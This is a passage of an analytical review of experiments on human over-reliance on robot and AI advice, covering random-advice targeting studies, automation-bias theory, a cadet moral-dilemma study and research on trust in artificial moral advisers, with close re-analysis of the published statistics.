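In the first experiment, about half of the participants sat two metres from a life-sized humanoid robot, and the rest saw the same robot projected at the same height. The second experiment ran online and used three virtual agents: the humanoid, a box-like machine that spoke the same lines, and the same machine with its opinions shown only in a text box.

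| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Fired or withdrew against their first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
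| Change in confidence, answer kept after agreement | +16 points | +16 points |
| Change in confidence, answer kept after disagreement | −9 points | −8 points |

The robot's physical presence made no significant difference. In the second experiment, people reversed their decisions in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text box. The talking robots thanked people who changed their minds and questioned those who didn't, so politeness might explain some reversals, but people reversed almost as often with the text box. The review *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes a study in which participants followed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment, another motive that doesn't require trust.

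Participants were less willing to reverse an initial identification of civilians than one of enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice more when it tells them to harm somebody than when it tells them to hold back.

Neither sample consisted of soldiers, and the researchers stress that the task doesn't resemble real target identification. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract Schneier quotes, reports an aversion to algorithmic advice in a test of 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting aid. A reader commented under Schneier's post that the study compared advice from an AI with advice from human analysts. If so, both results can be true, because people may prefer human advice and still follow either kind too often.

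### What it costs to follow a coin

With a useful aid, it is hard to tell reliance from over-reliance, because someone who follows it gains on some decisions and loses on others. Random advice contains no information about the target, so there is nothing to gain from it. Let *p* be the chance that a person's first answer is right and *q* the chance that she reverses when the robot disagrees, whether or not she was right. She ends up right if she keeps a right answer or reverses a wrong one:

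accuracy after disagreement = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*(2*p* − 1)

If *p* is above one half, every increase in *q* lowers her expected accuracy:

| Share of disagreements in which she reverses | First answers 72% right | First answers 65% right | First answers 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 65% | 50% |
| 25% | 61% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 39% | 42.5% | 50% |
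| 100% | 28% | 35% | 50% |

The robot's advice was random, so it was right in half of all rounds. But when the robot disagreed with the participant, it was right only if the participant was wrong, which was about 28% of the time in the first experiment.

People in the first experiment reversed their answers in 58.3% of disagreements. If they had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate, they would have ended up right in 46% of disagreements. They were right in 53.8%, so they must have kept right answers more often than wrong ones. These figures imply that they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. In every 100 disagreements, they gave up about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones, a net loss of 18. For comparison, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that wrong AI suggestions misled people with experience of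 AI in 32.3% of cases and people without it in 40.2%.

The second experiment's figures are less consistent with each other. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, they would have ended up right in about 45% of disagreements. The paper reports 41.3%, which implies that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but its regression showed the opposite. One of the published numbers is probably wrong, and somebody could check this with the public data.

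The often-quoted fall in accuracy, from about 70% to about 50% in UC Merced's news release *Study* (2024), also applies only to disagreements. People almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over all 12 rounds fell by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, still a large loss from advice that people were free to ignore.

### Did participants have reason to listen?

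Participants didn't know that the advice was random, and it is sensible to defer to a more accurate adviser, as it was with the 95% reliable air traffic aid. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Someone with those beliefs should have sided with the robot nearly every time, unless unusually sure of their own answer, so a reversal rate of two in three is, if anything, low.

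Whether the participants' beliefs were reasonable depends on what they had been told and shown. The robot told them that it was fallible and that the final decision was theirs. But it also claimed that it could process images of this kind, using software separate from the program that displayed them, and the researchers introduced it as a partner offering an independent assessment. In the first experiment it even turned towards the pictures as if watching them. In fact it processed no images. An aid can be called fallible whether it is right 95% of the time or half the time, so the warning gave people little reason to trust the robot less than their own memory of a picture they had seen for two-thirds of a second.

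Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. The disagreements were weaker evidence of this than they seem. If a participant is right 72% of the time and knows it, a robot that is right 95% of the time would disagree with her in about 30% of rounds, and the probability of exactly six disagreements in 12 rounds would be 8%. For a robot that is right 75% of the time, those figures are 39% and 17%, and for a random one they are 50% and 23%. Six disagreements are therefore slight evidence against the robot being excellent and hardly any evidence against it being decent. A participant who thought she was guessing would learn nothing from them, because any robot would disagree with her half the time.

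People also tended to defer when they were less sure of their own answers, which is when deferring made the most sense. In the first experiment, their confidence had averaged 49 for answers they reversed and 66 for answers they kept despite contrary advice. People followed wrong advice and became less accurate, which is over-reliance in the behavioural sense, but the experiments don't show that this was foolish given what the researchers had led them to believe.

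Feedback might have corrected those beliefs. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a given answer. When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that was right half the time persuaded 77% of those it disagreed with on the first question and 54% on the fourth. Without feedback, students followed an always-wrong model 48% of the time and an always-right model 38% of the time. People evidently find it hard to detect a bad adviser from its advice alone, and Holbrook's participants had even less information to judge by.

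### Too much trust, or a shortcut

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two explanations of why people follow a machine against the evidence. On the *overtrust account*, they believe the machine is more capable than it is. On the *cognitive-heuristic account*, they use its output as a shortcut to avoid the effort of finding and weighing information, which doesn't require them to believe the machine is superior.

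The paper also distinguishes *weak* from *strong* automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that she could easily have checked, which is a kind of negligence. In the strong form, she has considered the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this *epistemic deference*, which means treating another agent's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent.

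Holbrook's participants formed their own judgement and then abandoned it, which looks like the strong form. The weak form could hardly have occurred, because the symbols had disappeared and left nothing to check. But searching one's memory again is tiring, so an unsure person may still take a shortcut and accept the second opinion without considering how good the robot is.

Holbrook and colleagues favour trust as the explanation, because the robot's disagreement had more influence on people who rated it as more intelligent. (In the follow-up analyses of disagreements alone, the printed coefficients are negative, which would mean the opposite, though the coding may differ there.) However, participants gave these ratings after the last round, so the relationship could run the other way, as with trust in the air traffic aids. Someone who has just deferred to a robot six times has a motive to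 rate it as intelligent.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring when unsure can be a bias even if it may seem rational, because calibration compares reliance with the system's actual performance, regardless of the user's confidence. They describe a loan officer who is unsure of his own favourable judgement and defers to an AI's high-risk label, even though he knows that its data underrepresent applicants like this one. The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the AI. Holbrook's participants had no such reason, so they overtrusted the robot by the paper's definition but did not make the officer's mistake.

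Several experiments could separate the two accounts:

- Tell one group that the robot is right 50% of the time and another that it is right 90% of the time, and give both the same random advice. If trust drives the reversals, the first group should almost stop reversing. If people reverse from habit, the gap should be small.
- Pay people for accuracy, or give them a second task to do at the same time. The shortcut account predicts fewer reversals with the payment and more with the extra task, even if ratings of the robot stay the same.
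- Let people replay the photographs at the cost of a few seconds. Someone who takes a shortcut would skip the replay, while someone who trusts the robot too much might watch it and still defer.

Evidence on knowing deference is mixed. The life-support follow-up by Manzey and colleagues found only one clear case. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a trust game by Klingbeil and others in which some players had judged a partner very likely to defect. Of these players, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as an AI's. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. This suggests that a belief about AI influenced the players, although the label could also have triggered a habit.

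Jones and colleagues found that many students still relied on a model after losing trust in it. The model was always wrong, and feedback had shown students this four times in a row, yet it still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question. They rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. Overtrust alone doesn't easily explain this result, but the result isn't clear evidence that students were using a shortcut either. The model gave arguments for its answer, and students had little confidence on the fifth question, so some may have found the argument convincing on its merits.

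### Slowing people down

Jovchevski and colleagues think that strong automation bias defeats the purpose of keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions. An operator who says "I saw evidence against it, but the system is usually right" has given a reason to trust the system but none that concerns the person she is about to kill. They accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people on something people can't verify.

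Their remedy is *friction*, design features that make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. One is the *Reflection Machine*, a program that prompts the user to consider why the aid might have made this recommendation and what it could have overlooked. Another is the *defeater*, a built-in warning that casts doubt on the aid's data or presents evidence for a different answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request.

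Holbrook's results raise doubts about whether deliberating first would help. Participants had unlimited time, and they gave an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, yet they still reversed most of the time. Warning people about the robot's reliability, for example by saying it had been right on 50 of its last 100 images, looks more promising for this task. The warning would work by correcting people's beliefs, so it should help much less if they are taking a shortcut.

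Friction also has drawbacks. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that it doesn't suit decisions that people must make in seconds, that users may start clicking through the questions as a formality, and that too many warnings could overload them. It can also stop people from taking good advice. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues that the paper describes, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with an AI's help. In 67 cases they replaced their own estimate with the AI's, which made the result worse in 38 and better in 29. Friction that prevented half of these changes at random would avoid about 19 errors but lose 14 or 15 improvements.

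## Three months with a robot adviser: cadets, soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Chad Tossell and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work with a mission assistant for three months, then asked each cadet how to divide millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians, a question with no agreed answer. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, had only just met the robot whose advice they followed, and every target had a true identity.

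The cadets were 19 years old on average and were taking a course in military strategy. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them a humanoid robot assistant and 21 a human one. Both did the same jobs in command-and-control exercises, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. After a final simulation, the cadets answered the dilemma three times: without advice, after their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and after it recommended minimising civilian deaths. Both groups received the advice in writing.

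The cadets first answered without advice, so the study could measure reliance by whether they changed their answers after receiving it. It also measured moral choice. The paper reports no ratings of trust, so the only evidence on trust comes from the cadets' written explanations. The assistants did not differ in autonomy, because both only gave advice.

### Five ways to divide the deaths

The dilemma comes from *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022). Country A is certain to win its war against country B. If it fights only B's army, 6 million soldiers and almost no civilians will die. If it bombs B's civilians until B surrenders, 4 million civilians and almost no soldiers will die. It can also combine the two, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills.

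Tossell and colleagues turned this into five options. The last column shows the split that the original dilemma implies, rounded to whole millions:

| Option | Who dies | Approximate total deaths | Civilians + soldiers, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All soldiers, no civilians | 6 million | 0 + 6 |
| 2 | Most soldiers, few civilians | 6 million | 1 + 5 |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million | 2 + 3 |
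| 4 | Most civilians, few soldiers | 5 million | 3 + 2 |
| 5 | All civilians, no soldiers | 4 million | 4 + 0 |

Without rounding, the totals would be 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 million. Rounding makes option 1 look as deadly as option 2, and option 3 as deadly as option 4. By the stated totals, a cadet who moves from 1 to 2 lets more civilians die without reducing total deaths, yet the study counts this as a move towards minimising deaths.

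In the earlier drone and attack tasks, an aid could change people's choices by correcting their arithmetic. That explanation is much less plausible here, because the cadets were given the approximate casualties for each option and didn't have to multiply probabilities or judge distances.

### Two disputable labels

Tossell and colleagues call the first recommendation utilitarian because it favours option 5, which has the fewest deaths. They call the second, which favours option 1, deontological. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong because they break a duty or violate a right, even if they have better consequences. The researchers presume that the second recommendation rests on the principle that civilians have a claim to protection that soldiers lack.

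A utilitarian could reject the first recommendation because total deaths are only a rough measure of welfare, and because a country that wins by bombing civilians may encourage others to do the same in later wars. The laws of war also prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians, as Guzmán and colleagues point out, so the assistant was recommending a war crime if the cadets' version kept the bombing.

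The second label is weaker still, because "minimise civilian deaths" is also an instruction to minimise a number. Suppose someone has no rule against killing civilians and simply adds up lives, but counts each civilian as *w* soldiers. Sparing 4 million civilians is then better than sparing 6 million soldiers whenever

4 × *w* > 6, or *w* > 1.5.

So a person who thinks one civilian matters as much as two soldiers will choose the "deontological" option purely for its consequences. Tossell and colleagues acknowledge that, because every option was an outcome, the study can't show whether the cadets' principles changed.

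Whether the soldiers chose to fight also matters. Guzmán and colleagues gave 1,745 people many versions of the dilemma and estimated the weight they put on civilians, on a scale where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally. The weight was 0.61 when the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians opposed the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Several cadets wrote that soldiers had "signed up" to fight, so they may have been thinking of consent as much as of a rule against killing the innocent.

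Compromises (options 2 to 4) made up 61% of the cadets' first answers, and 71% of Guzmán's participants chose a compromise at least once. Guzmán and colleagues treat such choices as evidence that people weigh moral values against each other, contrary to the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that an emotional alarm against harming bystanders is non-negotiable. Greene replied that his theory allows compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that the theory can't explain why people's compromises were so consistent across different versions. The cadets saw only one version, so their consistency can't be checked. Some may have weighed the lives carefully, and others may have picked a middle option because they were unsure.

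### Thirty cadets shifted, and one kept the shift

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer, and the median answer rose from 2 to 3 (p < 0.001). After the opposing recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and the median fell back to 2. About 53% of the 30 returned to their first answer.

About half of the first shifts were probably just one step. The paper's test ranks all the changes by size and adds up the ranks of those that went against the trend, which gives 8. That total would fit if 15 of the 30 changes were one step, the rest were larger, and only one cadet moved away from the advice, by one step. The paper's table gives a slightly different figure for the human-advised group, so there may have been two such cadets. If we treat the steps as equal, going from 2 to 3 when the advice points to 5 is a weight of advice of one third.

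The published counts also make it possible to work out how many cadets took each path:

| Path | Cadets |
|---|---|
| Never changed | 26 |
| Changed after the first advice, then returned to their first answer | 16 |
| Changed after the first advice, then ended more protective of civilians than they began | 13 |
| Changed after the first advice, then ended less protective of civilians than they began | 1 |
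| Changed only after the second advice, to protect more civilians | 6 |

Tossell and colleagues say that nearly half of those who shifted "adopted a lasting change". Fourteen cadets did, but only one of them ended closer to the first recommendation than he or she began. If the advice had a lasting effect, almost all of it came from the second recommendation.

The paper calls the second shift a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after a temporary influence. This fits the 16 cadets who returned exactly to their first answer, but not the 19 who ended more protective of civilians than they began, because people reasserting their own values should stop at their first answer. Those 19 may simply have followed the latest advice. The 16 may have done so too, since a cadet who began at option 1, moved to 3 and went back to 1 ended both at her first answer and at the option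 the assistant now favoured.

### Was the robot as persuasive as the human?

The first recommendation changed the answers of 20 of the 41 robot-advised cadets (49%) and 10 of the 21 human-advised cadets (48%). Of these, 18 robot-advised cadets and all 10 human-advised cadets changed their answers again after the second recommendation. Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgments as effectively as human advisers.

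The sample is too small for that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in first shifts runs from about 25 percentage points fewer with the robot to 27 points more, so one adviser could have been much more persuasive than the other.

An *equivalence test* is designed for this problem. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test whether the data exclude a difference that large. Tossell and colleagues describe such a test in their methods, with a margin of 0.75 points, but don't report its result. They also describe the margin as 25% of the scale's range, but a scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4, so 0.75 is about 19% of it.

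Even the smaller margin, 0.75 points, is wide. If half of the 30 shifts were one step and the others at least two, the average shift across all 62 cadets was at least 0.7 points and probably less than 1, so the margin would be about as large as the effect itself. The advisers might have passed the equivalence test even if one of them had barely influenced the cadets.

The written format may also have hidden a difference between the human-advised and robot-advised groups. When the advice arrived, both groups read the same sentences, and only the adviser's name differed. One human-advised cadet wrote that he or she didn't remember who the assistant was. Spoken advice from an adviser the cadets could see would have been a fairer test of whether it matters that an adviser is a robot.

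### Distrusting the robot's morals and agreeing with its advice

The researchers asked the cadets to explain their second and third answers, and sorted the explanations into four themes:

| Theme | Robot-advised, after first advice | Robot-advised, after second advice | Human-advised, after first advice | Human-advised, after second advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising total deaths | 20 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
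| Protecting civilians | 14 | 24 | 6 | 11 |
| Trust in the assistant | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Soldiers' duty | 6 | 12 | 3 | 6 |

Some cadets repeated the first recommendation's reasoning and wrote that they had chosen the lowest number of deaths. Others followed the recommendation only in part. One accepted the aim of reducing deaths but chose the next best option, because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Many rejected the recommendation outright because civilians had no part in the fighting.

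Several robot-advised cadets objected to their adviser being a robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another found the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. This resembles the drone missions, where people had more capacity trust and less moral trust in the AI than in the human. One human-advised cadet called the adviser an idiot, but none questioned his basic capacity for moral reasoning.

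Half of the robot-advised cadets nevertheless shifted after the robot's first recommendation. Only eight of the whole robot-advised group mentioned trust or distrust at that point, so at least 12 of the 20 who shifted gave neither as a reason. The paper doesn't report how many cadets expressed distrust and shifted anyway, a number that would show directly whether people can be influenced by an adviser whose moral judgment they reject.

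One cadet probably ended up agreeing with the assistant without relying on it. After the first recommendation, the cadet kept the same answer, citing distrust of the AI's morals. After the second, the cadet wrote, "My original response aligns with the advice of the SIEMA" (the study's name for the assistant). Tossell and colleagues suggest that the cadet had come to see the merit of the AI's suggestion. But the assistant had reversed its advice between the two recommendations, so the simpler reading is that it now recommended something close to what the cadet already believed.

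Fewer than one explanation in twelve said that the cadet was just following the assistant, and the researchers infer that the cadets weren't obeying unthinkingly. This is weak evidence, because a future officer has good reason not to write that she let a robot decide who should die, and people often can't identify what influenced them. The explanations also evidently don't match the choices closely. In the human-advised group, all ten cadets who had shifted moved back after the second recommendation, but cadets mentioned total deaths almost as often then as after the first.

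The trust theme covered statements of distrust as well as trust, so the fall from 11 mentions to 6 doesn't mean that the cadets trusted the assistants less. The fall is also not statistically significant. The paper reports χ² = 7.11 (p = 0.008) from McNemar's test, but χ² would be at most 3.2 (p = 0.07) even if five cadets dropped the theme and nobody took it up. The reported χ² values for minimising deaths and protecting civilians are also higher than the counts allow, though those changes could still be significant.

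The 101 explanations that Tossell and colleagues analysed included all 42 possible ones from the human-advised group but only 59 of 82 from the robot-advised group. In calculating percentages, they counted a cadet who wrote nothing as one who didn't mention the theme, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

### Asking again without advice

The study had no group that answered the dilemma again without advice, so we don't know how many cadets would have changed their answers anyway. People often change such answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people rate six dilemmas about killing one person to save five, then rate them again about a week later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint.

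That 49% is almost the same as the cadets' 48%, but the comparison exaggerates the problem because the cadets answered again immediately and could remember what they had just chosen. More importantly, nearly all of the cadets' changes followed the advice, whereas random changes should go up about as often as down. Estimating the size of the effect would still require a control group, but the direction of the changes is good evidence that something about the advice mattered.

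The five-option scale may have made changes more common. It let a cadet move one step without reversing her decision, and a two-option version would have recorded many of these shifts as no change. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, gave people reasons for and against their decisions in two-option dilemmas, and most kept their first decision whatever reasons they read.

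A second useful control would present the same considerations without an adviser. For example, the survey could remind cadets that the options differ in total deaths. If as many cadets shifted after that reminder as after the robot's advice, the consideration itself would be the cause, and the robot and the three months of teamwork would have contributed little. A group that first met the robot on the day of the test would show whether the long acquaintance mattered.

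Every cadet also received the two recommendations in the same order. If half had heard the case for protecting civilians first, the rebound explanation would predict that they too ended near their original answers. If people mainly follow the latest advice, that half would instead have ended more willing to sacrifice civilians than when they began.

The study also leaves open whether the assistant's level of autonomy affects these results. The researchers could have tested this by giving some cadets an assistant that submitted its preferred option unless they objected, and others an assistant that only recommended one.

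### How expectations could produce both shifts

*Demand characteristics* are cues that let participants guess what a researcher hopes to find. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* traces the idea to Martin Orne, who noticed that people try to help science by playing the "good subject". The cadets' survey contained strong cues. Cadets answered the same question three times and received a recommendation before the second and third answers, so they could easily guess that the researchers wanted to know whether advice changes people's minds.

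Suppose that a cadet's private view *b* never changes, but that she reports an answer some fraction *h* of the way towards the recommended option *a*:

reported answer = *b* + *h* × (*a* − *b*)

The first recommendation points to option 5 and the second to option 1. Rounded to the nearest option, the formula gives these answers:

| Private view | Fraction of the way she goes | First answer | After the first advice | After the second advice |
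|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | One third | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Three fifths | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | One third | 5 | 5 | 4 |

These four cadets reproduce the main patterns in the data. One never changes answer, another shifts and then returns exactly to the original answer, the third shifts and then overshoots it on the way back, and the last changes only after the second recommendation. None of them has revised a moral view or come to trust the assistant. The same formula would describe cadets who sincerely gave some weight to whichever recommendation they had read last, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether cadets were persuaded or just being polite.

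Research suggests that expectation effects are usually too small to fully explain the first shift in the cadets' answers. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which pooled 252 effects from 52 studies, found that telling people the hypothesis shifted their responses by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The cadets' first shift was at least 0.7 points, or nearly 0.6 standard deviations of their first answers, so an average expectation effect would account for at most a little over a third of it.

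Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) found even less in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. In one experiment, 752 people decided whether a vet should quit a job that involved infecting animals for medical research. Telling participants which answer the researchers expected made no significant difference to their answers.

Expectation effects are more of a concern with the cadets, however. Woodley and colleagues note that these effects have appeared consistently only in small, in-person student samples and with especially pronounced cues. The cadets were a small sample of students who took part through a course, and a recommendation to choose a particular outcome is a pronounced cue. Woodley and colleagues also describe earlier economic experiments in which telling participants that they would do the researchers a favour by acting in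 a certain way shifted behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations, a range that includes the cadets' shift.

Researchers could test the explanation by telling some cadets that the survey had picked the assistant's recommendation at random. Cadets who want to be helpful might still change their answers, but those who change them out of respect for the assistant's judgment should stop doing so. Somebody unconnected with the study could also put a similar dilemma to the cadets a month later, with no assistant involved. If those who had last heard the case for protecting civilians still chose to protect more of them than they had at first, politeness would be an unlikely reason.

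## Artificial moral advisers: distrust of utilitarian advice and its effect on choices

Some cadets in the three-month study distrusted the robot's morals but agreed with its argument for reducing deaths. Larger studies of civilians have found a similar gap between trust and agreement. These studies use *artificial moral advisers*, AI systems that recommend what to do in an ethical dilemma. Most examine either how much people trust the adviser or how its advice changes their choices, but not both.

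### Less trust in AI, and less in advisers who endorse killing

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four preregistered studies from the University of Kent, with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 people each read two dilemmas. In one, killing somebody was the means of saving others. For example, a man could smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding everyone else hiding in the cellar. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when a character redirects poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients into a room with one.

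Participants first said what they thought the character should do. They then read an adviser's recommendation, which was based on either the greater good or a duty not to kill, and rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. They also rated how willing they would be to trust the adviser on other issues and how much they would blame somebody for following the advice. Each participant saw either only human advisers or only AI advisers.

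The human and AI advisers gave the same justifications, but people trusted the AI less (F(1, 1004) = 41.75, p < 0.001). Averaged over the conditions, the paper's coefficients imply a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. People were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, and they put more blame on anyone who followed its advice. The second study, with 1,030 people, found a similar gap in trust (β = 0.29). These differences are modest, and ratings of the AI still tended to be above the midpoint of the scale, so "distrust" here means trusting the AI less than a human rather than considering it untrustworthy.

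People trusted the non-utilitarian adviser more in dilemmas where killing was the means to the greater good, and the utilitarian adviser more where the death was a side effect. Their own views followed the same pattern, so they may simply have trusted whichever adviser agreed with them.

Myers and Everett therefore controlled for agreement. Their second study also added dilemmas about impartial help, such as whether a man should give his savings to a charity that fights malaria abroad or towards a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The table shows how much more people trusted the non-utilitarian adviser, in standard deviations, if they neither agreed nor disagreed with the advice:

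| Dilemmas | Favoured the utilitarian option | Opposed it | Extra trust in a non-utilitarian AI | Extra trust in a non-utilitarian human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, killing as a means | 42% | 46% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Study 1, killing as a side effect | 70% | 18% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Study 2, killing as a means | 45% | 47% | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Study 2, impartial help | 22% | 67% | −0.03 | 0.04 |

(The figures for humans are sums of two of the paper's coefficients, which appear to use a utilitarian AI as the baseline.)

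People penalised a human more than an AI for endorsing killing, but the difference was significant only in the second study (p = 0.019). The penalty for the AI was small and, on a rough calculation, indistinguishable from zero. Agreement with the advice mattered much more, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.63.

The paper's significance tests for these adjusted differences are doubtful. For impartial help, it reports an F of 74.49 with a p of 0.861, but an F that large would be overwhelming evidence of a difference. The researchers probably calculated the F before adding agreement to the model. If they did the same in the first study, the F of 22.71 that they cite as evidence of distrust of utilitarians in the side-effect dilemmas reflects a preference for utilitarians before the adjustment. The coefficients still suggest a small penalty, which other researchers could check because the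 data are public.

The penalty may also depend on which dilemmas researchers use. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, point out that earlier research on trust in utilitarians used a limited set of sacrificial dilemmas and did not test whether trust depends on the harm being fatal.

### People expect AI to be utilitarian

Participants in the second study were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice or a human gave utilitarian advice (F(1, 1026) = 33.51, p < 0.001). The other two studies tested this expectation that AIs would be more utilitarian than humans by hiding which advisers were human.

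In the larger study, 377 people read about James, whose office will explode and kill five colleagues unless he kills a different colleague, chosen at random. One variation replaced James with Julie, which should make no moral difference. In another, the explosion would kill about 1,000 people. One adviser always recommended killing the colleague, and another never did. A third recommended it only to save 1,000 people, and a fourth only when the killer was Julie.

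People had the most trust in the adviser that never recommended killing and the least in the one that changed its mind because of Julie (F(3, 1128) = 249.56, p < 0.001, η² = 0.40). Trust in the other two did not differ significantly (p = 0.125). When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the one that always recommended killing, about twice the share expected from random guessing. People most often picked the adviser that never recommended killing as the human (38.2%).

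An earlier, smaller study of 189 people used three advisers and the crying-baby dilemma. None of the advisers always recommended killing, so the study couldn't show whether people liked consistency or the refusal to kill. The larger study suggests that they liked both, since they trusted the consistent utilitarian adviser more than the one that changed its advice for no good reason.

Myers and Everett suggest that people may dislike machines making moral decisions partly because they expect machines to be consistently utilitarian. This is plausible, but people also trusted advisers less when the advice surprised them. People expect utilitarian advice from an AI, which may be why such advice reduces trust in an AI less than it reduces trust in a human.

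### After advice, people abandon utilitarian choices more readily

In the last of the four studies in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a University of Regensburg dissertation (Wolff, 2026), participants made decisions in sacrificial and everyday dilemmas, received advice from an AI or a human, and then decided again. The Kent studies did not include this second decision. Participants changed their decisions substantially more often when the advice opposed their first choice. In sacrificial dilemmas, this was particularly true of people who had first chosen the utilitarian option. AI and human advice had similar effects.

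For someone who has chosen to sacrifice one person to save several, opposing advice is advice against the sacrifice. People who change this choice after such advice are therefore moving away from utilitarianism, so the instability of these choices is not evidence that utilitarian advice is persuasive. The result fits Wolff's first study, where only advice to respect a moral rule had much effect.

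But utilitarian choices can become more common overall even if they are less stable than non-utilitarian ones. Suppose everyone receives opposing advice, which changes 30% of utilitarian first choices and 15% of non-utilitarian ones. If 60 out of 100 people first choose the utilitarian option, 18 abandon it and 6 adopt it, so the total falls to 48. If only 20 first choose it, 6 abandon it and 12 adopt it, so the total rises to 26.

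An adviser that gives everybody the same advice would have a different effect. In the group that begins with 60 utilitarians, an adviser that always recommends the sacrifice would add 6 utilitarian choices, and one that always opposes it would remove 18. So utilitarian advice can change some choices but be much less persuasive than the opposite advice.

Wolff found that people were more likely to revise their decisions if they considered the advice helpful. Helpful advice may change minds, but people who have just changed their minds also have a good reason to call the advice helpful. Wolff's third study offers some support for the first explanation. When an AI and a human gave conflicting advice at the same time, people's decisions depended on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, and little on which adviser gave it.

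### Are trust and influence simply different measures?

Even if people distrust utilitarian advisers, they sometimes follow utilitarian advice. Nearly half of the cadets moved towards fewer total deaths after their assistant recommended it. Myers and Everett also describe an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which people found it more acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to save others when the adviser endorsed the sacrifice than when the adviser opposed it, whether they believed the advice came from ChatGPT or a human. That comparison doesn't show that the endorsement persuaded anyone, because the same difference would appear if only the advice against pushing had an effect.

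Part of the answer is that people rate an adviser by considering what it might say about other problems, but when they choose, they only need to judge one recommendation. They can reasonably accept that recommendation and remain wary of the adviser's future advice. In the first two Kent studies, even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to agree with it less in future than with a human who had given the same advice.

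Ratings of advice can also differ from ratings of advisers. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with the columnist's on dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, rated the two equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when given a direct choice.

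Differences in measures do not fully explain the conflict, because some studies have found it within a single sample. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises research with 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, but still adjusted their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. People were therefore influenced by AI advisers despite trusting them less than humans, but their trust and choices were more consistent on the type of advice, as both favoured deontological advice.

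### Agreeing with the recommendation or with the reasons

People may also follow an adviser they distrust because they find its recommendation convincing, as some of the cadets seem to have done. The people who changed their minds in Wolff's fourth study can't already have agreed with the advice, because they had just chosen the opposite option. But the advice could have made them notice a consideration they had overlooked, or been enough to persuade those who were nearly undecided. In the first Kent study, about 12% of the answers to the means dilemmas were exactly at the midpoint, which suggests indecision.

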